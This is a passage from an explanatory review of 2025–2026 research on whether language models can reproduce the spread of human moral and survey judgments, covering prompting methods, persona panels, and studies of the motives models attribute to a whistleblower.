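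The forum's verdicts may not be independent either, because users can read earlier replies first. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the forum, in which some participants saw how the forum had split. Of those who learned that they were in the minority, 27.3% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. If forum users react the same way, the threads make people look more united than they are, and a panel that matched their private views would seem too divided.

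## Recovering the spread of human ratings

On the most divisive forum dilemmas, even the best models often returned the same verdict on almost every call. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for a single verdict, as each of those calls did, causes part of this uniformity. It compared this approach with prompts that ask directly how a group of people would answer.

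The main test used 144 short moral scenarios that a representative American sample had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from a 2023 study and half were new. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Alibaba's open model Qwen-3-32B. All four tracked the mean human ratings closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but a simulated panel can match the means without reproducing how much people disagreed.

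### Five ways to obtain a distribution

Dillion and colleagues compared five methods:

1. Repeated sampling: ask for one rating 500 times at temperature 1, and count how often each point on the scale comes up.
2. Stated shares: ask once, at temperature 0, for the probability that participants choose each of the nine ratings. The reply is already a distribution.
3. Mean and standard deviation (SD): ask for these two numbers and spread the probability over the nine ratings to match them.
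4. Expanded moments: also ask for the skewness (which side has the longer tail), the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and the position and size of any separate peaks. "Moments" is the statistical term for summary quantities of this kind.
5. Hybrid: average the distributions from methods 2 and 3, rating by rating.

An invented example shows how the replies become distributions. Suppose someone reads a partner's messages without asking, and people's ratings of this have a mean of −2.05 and an SD of 1.36, about the average SD in the study. In 500 calls, a model returns −2 in 450 and −3 in 50. It also gives the shares in the fourth column below. When asked separately for the mean and SD, it gives −1.5 and 1.5.

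A normal curve is the simplest way to turn a mean and standard deviation (SD) into the share of raters who give each rating. Each rating's share is the area under the curve within half a point of it, and the lowest and highest ratings also get the tails. With a mean of −1.5 and an SD of 1.5, the share for a rating of −3 is the area from −3.5 to −2.5, or from 1.33 to 0.67 SDs below the mean, which is 0.16 of the total.

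| Rating | People | Repeated sampling | Stated shares | Mean and SD | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.255 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
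| Earth mover's distance | | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Repeated sampling gives almost exactly the right mean, −2.1, but the worst distribution. The hybrid does best here because the stated shares are too harsh and the mean is too lenient, so their errors partly cancel. If both had been too harsh, the hybrid would have had little advantage. By either measure, the hybrid's distance is at most the average of its two components' distances.

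To turn expanded moments into a distribution, the researcher also has to choose a type of curve, because many distributions share the same mean, SD, skewness and kurtosis. They could represent two stated peaks by adding two curves in the stated proportions.

### Results on the moral scenarios

Each cell gives the total variation distance, then the earth mover's distance, averaged over the scenarios with a usable answer. Lower is better.

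| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 |
| Stated shares | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 |
| Mean and SD | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Expanded moments | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 |

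Repeated sampling had the largest total variation distance from the human ratings for every model. By earth mover's distance, however, the stated shares from GPT-3.5 and Qwen were worse than repeated sampling. Earth mover's distance depends on how far the answers would have to move to match the human ratings, so it is smaller for a narrow cluster near the human mean than for a wide distribution in the wrong place.

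The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did equally well with stated shares and the hybrid, while GPT-3.5 did much better with a mean and an SD than with nine separate shares. The fuller set of moments did worse than the mean and SD alone in seven of the eight comparisons. The prompt may explain this more than the extra moments do, because the expanded prompt asked eight questions at once. Dillion and colleagues found that a model's SD estimate was more useful when a prompt asked for nothing else.

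The scores for repeated sampling also reflect a difference in the question. That prompt asked for the model's own rating of the scenario, while the others asked about a sample of human participants. A model could be able to predict how people disagree and still give its own rating 500 times. The methods in the table therefore differ both in whose ratings the prompt requests and in whether it requests a single answer or a whole distribution.

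After one retry, Qwen had given usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, compared with 132 for the mean and SD and 142 for the expanded moments. The rest were incomplete, out of range or impossible to parse. When one half of the hybrid was missing, Dillion and colleagues used the other half alone. The hybrid covered 138 scenarios, so only 75 of Qwen's hybrid estimates (81 + 132 − 138) can have combined both halves, and 57 used only the mean and SD.

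Dillion and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 73 scenarios for which Qwen had usable answers by all five methods. Stated shares still did badly, with a total variation distance of 0.54 and an earth mover's distance of 1.95. For Qwen, the case against repeated sampling depends on which distance is used. Repeated sampling was still the worst method by total variation distance, at 0.61, but it was second best by earth mover's distance, at 1.10, behind expanded moments at 0.91.

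### Family values in 32 countries

The second test used the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks the same questions in many countries. Dillion and colleagues took 36 questions with fixed answer options from its 2022 survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries. This time the repeated-sampling prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, which removes the difference in wording that was present in the first test.

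They first asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to estimate each country's mean answer to each question. GPT-4.1 tracked the pattern of high and low answers better (its estimates correlated with the real means at 0.60, against 0.50 for Llama), but Llama's estimates were closer on average, with a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.34 against 0.43. GPT-4.1's errors were smallest for the United States (0.25), Italy (0.26) and Hungary (0.30), and largest for Japan (0.84) and Greece (0.81). Llama's were smallest for India (0.15) and South Africa (0.16), and largest for Japan (0.64) and Slovenia (0.53). France was among the five worst countries for both models, so neither was consistently more accurate for Western countries.

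Llama also answered as individual participants. The researchers drew 500 people from each country and gave the model each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of area. Llama answered 36 questions for each of the 16,000 profiles, making 576,000 predictions. The researchers compared 547,419 of these with the person's actual answer and found a correlation of 0.28 and a mean squared error of 1.84.

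Predicting the overall human average, 2.86, for every person and question would have given a smaller MSE than the personas did, because the published correlation, slope and average error imply that the human answers had a variance of at most about 1.6. The personas' answers contained some information about who would answer higher or lower, but they varied far more than such weak information justified.

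The personas were most accurate in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden (MSE 1.38 to 1.52) and least accurate in South Africa, the Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia and India (MSE 2.12 to 2.55). Llama estimated the means of India and South Africa best, but they were among the five countries where it predicted individuals worst. A model can estimate a country's mean well and still miss most individuals if people there differ widely. Conversely, in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), giving a model more of each person's profile made its individual predictions about immigration more accurate but moved the combined distribution further from the real one.

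Pooling the personas' answers gives a distribution that researchers can compare with the other methods. The table shows the fit to the combined answers from all 32 countries, in the same format as before.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Personas | not tested | 0.37 / 0.60 |
| Expanded moments | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Mean and SD | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.47 |
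| Stated shares | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.44 |

Repeated sampling was again the worst method, so the wording of the first test cannot fully explain its failure. Personas did better, but not as well as any of the four direct methods. The hybrid had the smallest earth mover's distance in 21 of 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Llama. Personas had the smallest distance only in Iceland and Germany, where their individual predictions were also the most accurate.

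### Why repeated answers vary less than people do

People disagree about an act because they differ in values, experience or how they read the situation. Repeated calls to an LLM with the same prompt vary only because it picks each word at random, using probabilities that need not match the shares of people who hold each view.

A model that guesses well may produce a bad sample. Suppose 60% of a population agree with a statement and the rest disagree. A model that always answers "agree" will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while one that answers "agree" at random in 60% of calls will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But 500 answers from the first model would contain no disagreement, even though 40% of the population disagree.

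*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found this trade-off on real data. It compared stated shares with ten repeated answers in 120 set-ups covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Stated shares were closer to the human split in 92.5% of the set-ups, but better at identifying the majority's label in only 28.3%.

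Raising the temperature adds little spread when a model strongly favours one answer. A temperature of T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If the model gives one answer 99.9% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 999 to 1. At temperature 2 they fall to about 32 to 1, and the model still gives that answer 97% of the time. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings of people's ability stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

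Personas should add the differences between people that repeated calls lack, but only if changing the persona changes the answer enough. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. The SD of the simulated answers was about half the human SD at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. A higher temperature makes each persona's own answers vary more, but the missing variation is between personas.

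Training seems to be one cause of the narrowness. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper at ICML 2026, those raters tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes models towards typical replies. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tuning on 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. A model scored 100 if it matched the spread of human answers perfectly, and 0 if it did no better than giving every answer an equal share. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered it where people were most divided. The tuned models were asked to state the shares themselves, so asking for a distribution does not fully avoid this problem.

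The variation in a model's output can still give some information about human disagreement. On one of the datasets in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), people agreed most about the texts where a model put the most probability on one label, although the pattern was uneven when the probability was less concentrated. A researcher might use such probabilities to find contested cases, but not to estimate how many people are on each side.

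### One question or a large panel

On the pooled ISSP answers, asking Llama directly for the share of people giving each answer matched the human results more closely than combining its personas' answers. Llama could therefore supply much of the information about how people disagree, so a lack of that information does not fully explain the panel's poorer fit.

Language models can describe a distribution of answers more accurately than they can reproduce it, which Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) call the knowledge-to-simulation gap in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first showed this with a biased coin. When the prompt gave the probability of heads, a model could state it correctly, but the model's probabilities for its next answer were far from it. On questions about opinions and books, GPT-4's answer probabilities had a total variation distance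 of 0.550 from people's answers, while the shares it stated had a distance of 0.229 (lower is closer). An uninformed guess that gave every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's answer probabilities but clearly worse than its stated shares.

A model that estimates what share of people would give each rating acts more like a pollster forecasting a result than like a sample of people. *Out of One, Many*, the paper that introduced silicon samples, gave the model one person's background at a time. If asking for the shares directly is more accurate, researchers who only want a population's distribution have little reason to simulate its members. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that, under conditions common in practice, models can predict a group's overall opinion better than human annotators can, partly because the models' estimates vary less.

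Averaging can still help a forecaster. One request at temperature 0 depends on one wording and one model, and both can bias the predicted shares. A researcher could vary the wording and the model and average the distributions, which would cancel the errors that differ but not the ones they share, as with single ratings. Dillion and colleagues' study therefore compares kinds of question more than it compares one request with many.

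The panel's disadvantage shrinks when each persona gives a probability for every answer instead of choosing one. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), asking the model directly about the whole population and averaging twenty repetitions gave errors of 2.13 to 2.90 percentage points on one set of survey items. Panels of 500 personas that gave probabilities had errors of 2.15 to 5.31 points, so the best panel about matched the best direct estimate. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, averaged the distributions given by 30 personas for each demographic group and found little gain from adding more. On the General Social Survey, an American survey, personas invented by the model had an average distance of 0.160 from the human answers, compared with 0.151 for prompts that only named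 the group. Personas built from answers to the same survey worked better, but they require human data.

A model may also estimate a population well from memory. Özkan's model estimated vote shares in a past national election to within a total variation distance of 0.051, while the personas raised the largest party's share from 42.6% to 88.0%. The result was well known before the model's training ended, so the accurate estimate shows recall rather than simulation. The ISSP questions carry a similar risk because the 2022 survey was its fifth round on family and gender roles.

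The 72 new moral scenarios are a better check because their answers could not have been in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5's stated shares had a distance of 0.31 on these scenarios, compared with 0.27 on the full set, which implies about 0.23 on the older ones. Some of the accuracy on the older scenarios could be due to memorization, though the new ones may also be harder. Repeated sampling had a distance of 0.53 on the new scenarios, so asking for shares kept most of its advantage there.

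Direct questions can also overstate the spread of human ratings. In Özkan's study, replacing a panel of simulated raters with a direct question raised the SD from 0.40–0.56 times the human SD to 1.26–1.37 times the human SD across all three model families tested.

The share of people who give each answer to a question does not show how one person's answers to different questions are related. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tests predicting each answer from the simulated person's earlier ones, which had mixed effects on the combinations of answers. If the predictions describe one consistent population, the order of the questions should not matter, so reversing the order is a useful check. A panel gives every simulated person a full set of answers, but those combinations may also be unrealistic.

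### Predicting disagreement but not error

Dillion and colleagues also asked the three GPT models to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people's ratings of each scenario would vary. The answers correlated with the actual SDs at 0.44 for GPT-3.5, 0.41 for GPT-4o mini and 0.49 for GPT-5. When the models estimated the SD itself, the correlations were 0.32, 0.35 and 0.53.

These correlations are moderate, and part of them may come from predicting the mean. On a scale from −4 to 4, the SD cannot exceed 1.25 if the average rating is −3.8, but it could reach 4 if the average is 0. A model that predicts which acts almost everyone condemns would therefore get some of the differences in spread right, even if it captured nothing else about disagreement.

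The models' confidence was a much worse predictor of their errors. Higher confidence was associated with smaller errors in the mean rating for GPT-3.5 (r = −0.21) and larger errors for GPT-4o mini (r = 0.20), and was nearly uncorrelated with error for GPT-5 (r = −0.02). This is partly because the models were asked how confident they were in their own moral ratings, not in a prediction of other people's. A model could report high confidence that an act is wrong without estimating whether the public agrees.

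The ISSP prompt did include a question about confidence in the estimated human mean, but confidence still did not consistently predict accuracy. Across questions and countries, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.22 for Llama but only −0.04 for GPT-4.1. For the 36 questions at the global level, GPT-4.1 was more confident where its errors were larger (r = 0.35). Confidence was more useful for judging GPT-5's stated shares of moral ratings, where its correlation with the total variation distance was −0.39. For GPT-3.5 the same correlation was 0.28, meaning that higher confidence went with larger errors. Keeping only the most confident estimates could therefore make a panel more or less accurate, depending on the model, and a researcher would need human ratings to find out which.

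## Persona effects on moral ratings and attributed motives

The personas in the ISSP panel came from real survey participants. Many studies use invented personas. Those studies show how much a persona changes a model's ratings, but not whether people with those traits would differ as much.

### Spread across personas and stability within one

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures two kinds of variation separately. Moral susceptibility is how much a model's ratings differ between personas. Moral robustness is how stable the ratings are when the model answers the same question again as the same persona.

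The questions came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items with answers from 0 to 5. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding right and wrong in half the items, and how much they agree with a moral statement in the rest. The items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Fifteen models answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1, which took 30,000 calls per model.

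For persona p and question q, let m(p,q) be the mean of the repeated ratings and s(p,q) their standard deviation. With P personas and Q questions, robustness and susceptibility are

R = 1 / [(1/PQ) Σₚ Σ_q s(p,q)]

S = (1/Q) Σ_q √[(1/P) Σₚ (m(p,q) − m̄(q))²]

where m̄(q) is the average of the persona means for question q. S is therefore the typical standard deviation between personas, in points on the scale, and R is one divided by the typical standard deviation within a persona.

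Suppose three personas answer one question four times each. The first always gives 1, the second gives 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the third always gives 5. Their means are 1, 3 and 5, so the susceptibility is S = √(8/3) = 1.63. The standard deviations of each persona's answers are 0, 1.15 and 0, which average 0.385, so the robustness is R = 1/0.385 = 2.6. A model that ignored the personas and always answered 3 would have infinite robustness and zero susceptibility, so high robustness alone doesn't show that a panel resembles a group of people.

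| Family | Models | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Across models, robustness (R) varied about 33-fold and susceptibility only 1.6-fold, and the two were uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Even in the least robust models, ratings varied more between personas than within one. An R of 3.3 means a standard deviation of about 0.3 points within a persona, compared with at least 0.7 between personas. But robustness falls quickly as temperature rises, so these values do not apply to panels run at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.

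Model family accounted for 96% of the differences in (log) robustness. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, where companies differ most. Susceptibility did not depend significantly on family, so they attribute it to the initial training on text. This second inference is weaker, because family still accounted for 54% of the differences in susceptibility, and with fifteen models in six families, a real effect could easily miss statistical significance.

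The personas differed more on some moral questions than on others. Susceptibility was lower for fairness than for the questionnaire as a whole in all fifteen models, and lower for care in thirteen. Costa and colleagues picked two personas to illustrate large shifts. The average purity score across models was 4.40 with one and 1.02 with the other, compared with 1.95 without a persona. They had no human ratings for comparison, so a susceptibility of 0.75 could be too low, too high or about right.

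### Personas in evenly divided disputes

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only disputes where equal numbers of human voters blamed the poster and the other party, with more than five votes on each side. GPT-4o shortened each story to about 200 words. Before any debate began, four models rated who was more to blame, from 1 (strongly the poster) to 5 (strongly the other party).

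Each persona combined six attributes: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Political ideology was either left or right and either libertarian or authoritarian, which gave four values. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from about 10,000 possible combinations.

Politics and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Older personas were slightly harsher on the author than younger ones, and male personas harsher than female and non-binary ones. Among countries, Chinese personas rated the author most harshly and French personas most mildly. Social class had no significant effect. The effects of gender and country were significant for GPT-4o but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 4 Maverick, so a panel built on a different model might not show them.

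GPT-4o, Claude and Llama shared a bias towards blaming the author that none of these attributes removed. Their average ratings were below 3, meaning more blame for the author than for the others, in every persona group and also without a persona (2.86 for GPT-4o, 2.63 for Claude and 2.61 for Llama). Qwen3-235B leaned the other way, averaging 3.15 without a persona. A panel of personas on any of the first three models would therefore have a constant bias towards blaming the author.

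Llama's bias may come partly from the order of the options. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order, Llama's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2.72 to 2.59. Comparisons with the human average also need care because people gave yes/no verdicts. A human average of 3 means that people split evenly over which side to blame, whereas a model's 3 is an undecided rating.

Liu and colleagues note that several persona effects match the direction of findings in psychology, such as older adults judging accidental harm more severely. But the forum data do not include who cast each vote, so nobody can check whether the effects are the right size for these disputes.

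### How little politics explains

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate the same 131 disputes while playing 1,144 personas, each described by 26 attributes. In every model, the persona's politics explained an average of between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in each dispute's ratings. A share of 0.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, so a persona's politics barely predicted its rating.

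This is compatible with the finding that politics is among the strongest influences, because 500 personas rating 131 disputes give 65,500 ratings per model, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The set-ups also differ in that most of Xiao and colleagues' models are smaller, and with 26 attributes in the prompt, each may have less influence.

A weak effect of politics is not necessarily an error. Real conservatives and liberals may also largely agree about who is to blame in a quarrel between flatmates, and Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these disputes by political group. The result does show that a varied set of ratings need not come from the attributes a researcher cares about. They measured variety by the effective number of answer options in use:

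E = 1 / Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of personas that choose option c. E is 1 if all personas agree and 5 if they use all five options equally. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, had the widest range, at 4.27, yet politics explained only 0.3% of its variance. Qwen3-4B had the narrowest, at 1.20, and gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the disputes.

Some persona effects on a personality questionnaire were far too large. Xiao and colleagues compared personas described as high in a trait with personas described as low in it. In seven of the eight models, the two groups' answers were 4 to 14 standard deviations apart, whereas real groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on these traits. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the personas were set to extremes and real groups are not. Still, a persona can exaggerate a trait that its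 description states outright while its politics barely affects its moral ratings. Increasing the panel from 50 to 1,100 personas covered only slightly more of the range of human answers to the questionnaire.

A persona's description can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3.5 models 25 personas and 62 moral stories from psychology papers, such as whether one may kill someone to save others. The persona that best matched the answers of 25 people per story was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy", with 37.1% agreement, although nothing about being cool suggests typical moral views. The worst was an anti-vaccine activist, at 18.5%. Part of the best persona's lead was probably luck, because the researchers picked it from the 25 using the same stories they scored it on. Agreement averaged about 29% across all personas, compared with 20.2%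 for one model and 32.3% for the other without a persona.

### A whistleblower's character and motives

People may give the same rating of blame or permissibility for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked whether simulated raters that match people's ratings also match their reasons. They used a workplace case and human data from an earlier study by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues.

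In the case, a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 28 items. Sixteen were traits such as honest and loyal, which together measure moral character. The other twelve covered four possible motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm), with three items each.

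The 125 people in the first human sample read the events as something that had just happened in their own team, and the 742 in the second read them as something they had heard about later. For each version of each wording, five models answered as 200 personas, for 8,000 simulated respondents in all. Every persona was German and had an age, a gender and a student status, drawn to resemble the matching human sample. The models ran at a temperature of 0.8.

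The personas made very little difference to the ratings. The two human samples differed by 15.7 years in average age. Changing a persona's age by that much changed its motive ratings by at most 0.22 points, for Llama's ratings of concern for others, and usually by less than 0.1. Being a student changed them by at most 0.18. The choice of model mattered far more. When Dr Bauer stayed silent in the first wording, the average duty rating was 1.01 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.88 from Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and Dreher could not tell whether the persona effects were too small, because the published human data did not include each participant's age or student status.

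The models did much better on moral character. People rated Dr Bauer's character higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, and so did every model. The table shows how the average rating changed from silence to reporting of any kind, in the first wording.

| Rating | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
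| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

The change in DeepSeek's ratings of moral character was within 0.11 points of the change in people's. But its ratings of concern for others rose by 1.74 points, while people's did not change. People thought that someone who reported was more likely to want to harm a colleague, while DeepSeek's ratings moved slightly the other way. Averaged over all versions, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, and intent to harm 1.07 points lower.

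The correlations between human and model averages for moral character ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, but each is based on only four averages and can hide an important error. In the first wording, Llama rated moral character almost the same for silence (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated them 2.70 and 3.38. Llama's correlation with the human averages was still above 0.9.

### What the human comparison can support

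Wu and Dreher also compared the two human samples. People who had heard about the events after the fact rated duty 0.34 points lower than people who read about them as recent events in their own team. Given the matching wording and personas, the models produced a difference of between −0.06 and +0.07.

Wu and Dreher reject the conclusion that people are sensitive to how they learned of the events and the models are not, because the human samples came from two separate studies. One study recruited through a university mailing list and a magazine's website, the other through an online panel. The first sample was younger, and 30% of it were students, compared with 6% of the second. Any of these factors could have produced the 0.34-point difference. Isolating the effect of the wording would require randomly assigning people from one pool to the two wordings. The researchers also chose this comparison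 after looking at the data and did not preregister their analyses.

Wu and Dreher acknowledge other limits. The study covers one English-language scenario and five models, and its personas vary in only three respects. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort estimates of how two ratings are related. For example, Gemini gave duty the maximum score in every response about reporting to the hospital or the authorities. None of this affects the main mismatch on motives, which comes from comparing people and models on the same versions of the case.

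### The same mismatch in newer models

The follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), repeated the case with Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all five models rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower, as the five earlier models had. Each prompt this time contained a single item, so the earlier mismatch cannot be a side effect of rating 28 items together.

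Using more personas hardly changed Gemma's ratings. The results with 200 personas per version were within 0.03 of those from a pilot with 20, on a scale where 0 and 1 stand for opposite motives.

Wu and Shi then looked for the source of the mismatch inside Gemma. A model could give low ratings for malice because little in its internal activity indicates malice, or because training has taught it not to report what is there. To distinguish these, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then put the probe's reading and the model's rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite.

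The results for reporting to the hospital were:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the internal readings and the ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the model represented these motives more strongly than it rated them. For the two benevolent motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Wu and Shi preregistered this test and ran it on new simulated respondents. The result applies to one model, and a probe detects only information that lies along a single direction in the model's activity, so a low reading does not rule out other traces of malice.

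Free-text answers showed a similar gap. In a parallel case about misleading advice at an insurance company, 201 people explained why an employee had acted that way. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on the version, mentioned that the employee wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When the added sentence was about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less. Gemma can therefore attribute malice, but unlike some people, it rarely does so unless the text gives a reason.

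Wu and Shi also tried to correct the ratings by changing Gemma's internal activity. Pushing the activity towards intent to harm brought the rating of that motive to the human average, but also raised the rating of concern for others, which was already too high. No single change reproduced the human pattern across all four motives.

### When the same verdict has different reasons

Suppose people's rating of a whistleblower's character equals their duty rating minus half their malice rating. If they rate duty 5 and malice 2, they rate character 4. A model that ignores malice and multiplies duty by 0.8 also gives 4. If a new detail raises the malice rating to 4 and leaves duty unchanged, people's character rating falls to 3 while the model's stays at 4. The model matched people in the first case only because of that case's particular duty and malice ratings, so a researcher who compared only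 the character ratings could not have foreseen the error.

Wu and Dreher found some evidence that people and models weigh motives differently. Among people, each extra point of perceived intent to harm was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives and the version of the case held constant. In most models the association was weaker, with a change of between −0.07 and +0.01 points, and the difference from people was significant in four of the five. These are associations between ratings given in the same response, so they do not show that people or models inferred a motive first and then judged the character from it.

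The average ratings for each version show where the mismatch on motives could affect the verdict. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper rather than the authorities, people in the larger human sample rated duty 1.37 points lower, intent to harm 1.45 points higher and character 1.04 points lower. With the matching wording, the models' duty ratings fell by only 0.06 to 0.34 points, and their ratings of intent to harm rose by 0.31 to 0.96. Their character ratings fell by 0.30 to 0.59, at most about half the human drop. In the smaller sample, people's character ratings fell by 0.67. Llama's fell by more, 0.90, and the other four models' again fell by less.

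All five models predicted the correct direction of the difference between silence and reporting every time. However, four of them underestimated, in both samples, how much going to the press would damage a colleague's reputation. Testing only silence versus reporting would have missed this error, which would matter to a hospital using one of those models to predict how staff would view such a colleague.

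## Predicting one person's moral judgements

The personas in the whistleblower study specified only age, gender and student status, and these details barely changed their ratings. A person's earlier judgements should be better evidence of how they will judge the next case. Researchers have tried giving models people's past choices, forum comments, interviews and answers to long questionnaires.

### Twenty choices about a kidney

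*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used choices that 132 people had made in an earlier study. Each person saw 40 randomly generated pairs of patients and chose who should get the only available kidney, based on each patient's age, number of child dependents and daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. In one version of the data, people had to pick a patient, while in the other they could also flip a coin. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices in the prompt and asked a model to make the other 20 as if it were that person.

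For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to predict without any examples, and they fitted two simple programs to each person's 20 choices. One was a decision tree that reached an answer through at most four yes/no questions about the patients. The other was a neural network with two small hidden layers. Neither program had any prior information about kidneys, people or ethics.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

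| Predictor | Must pick: no examples | Must pick: 20 examples | Coin allowed: no examples | Coin allowed: 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
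| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
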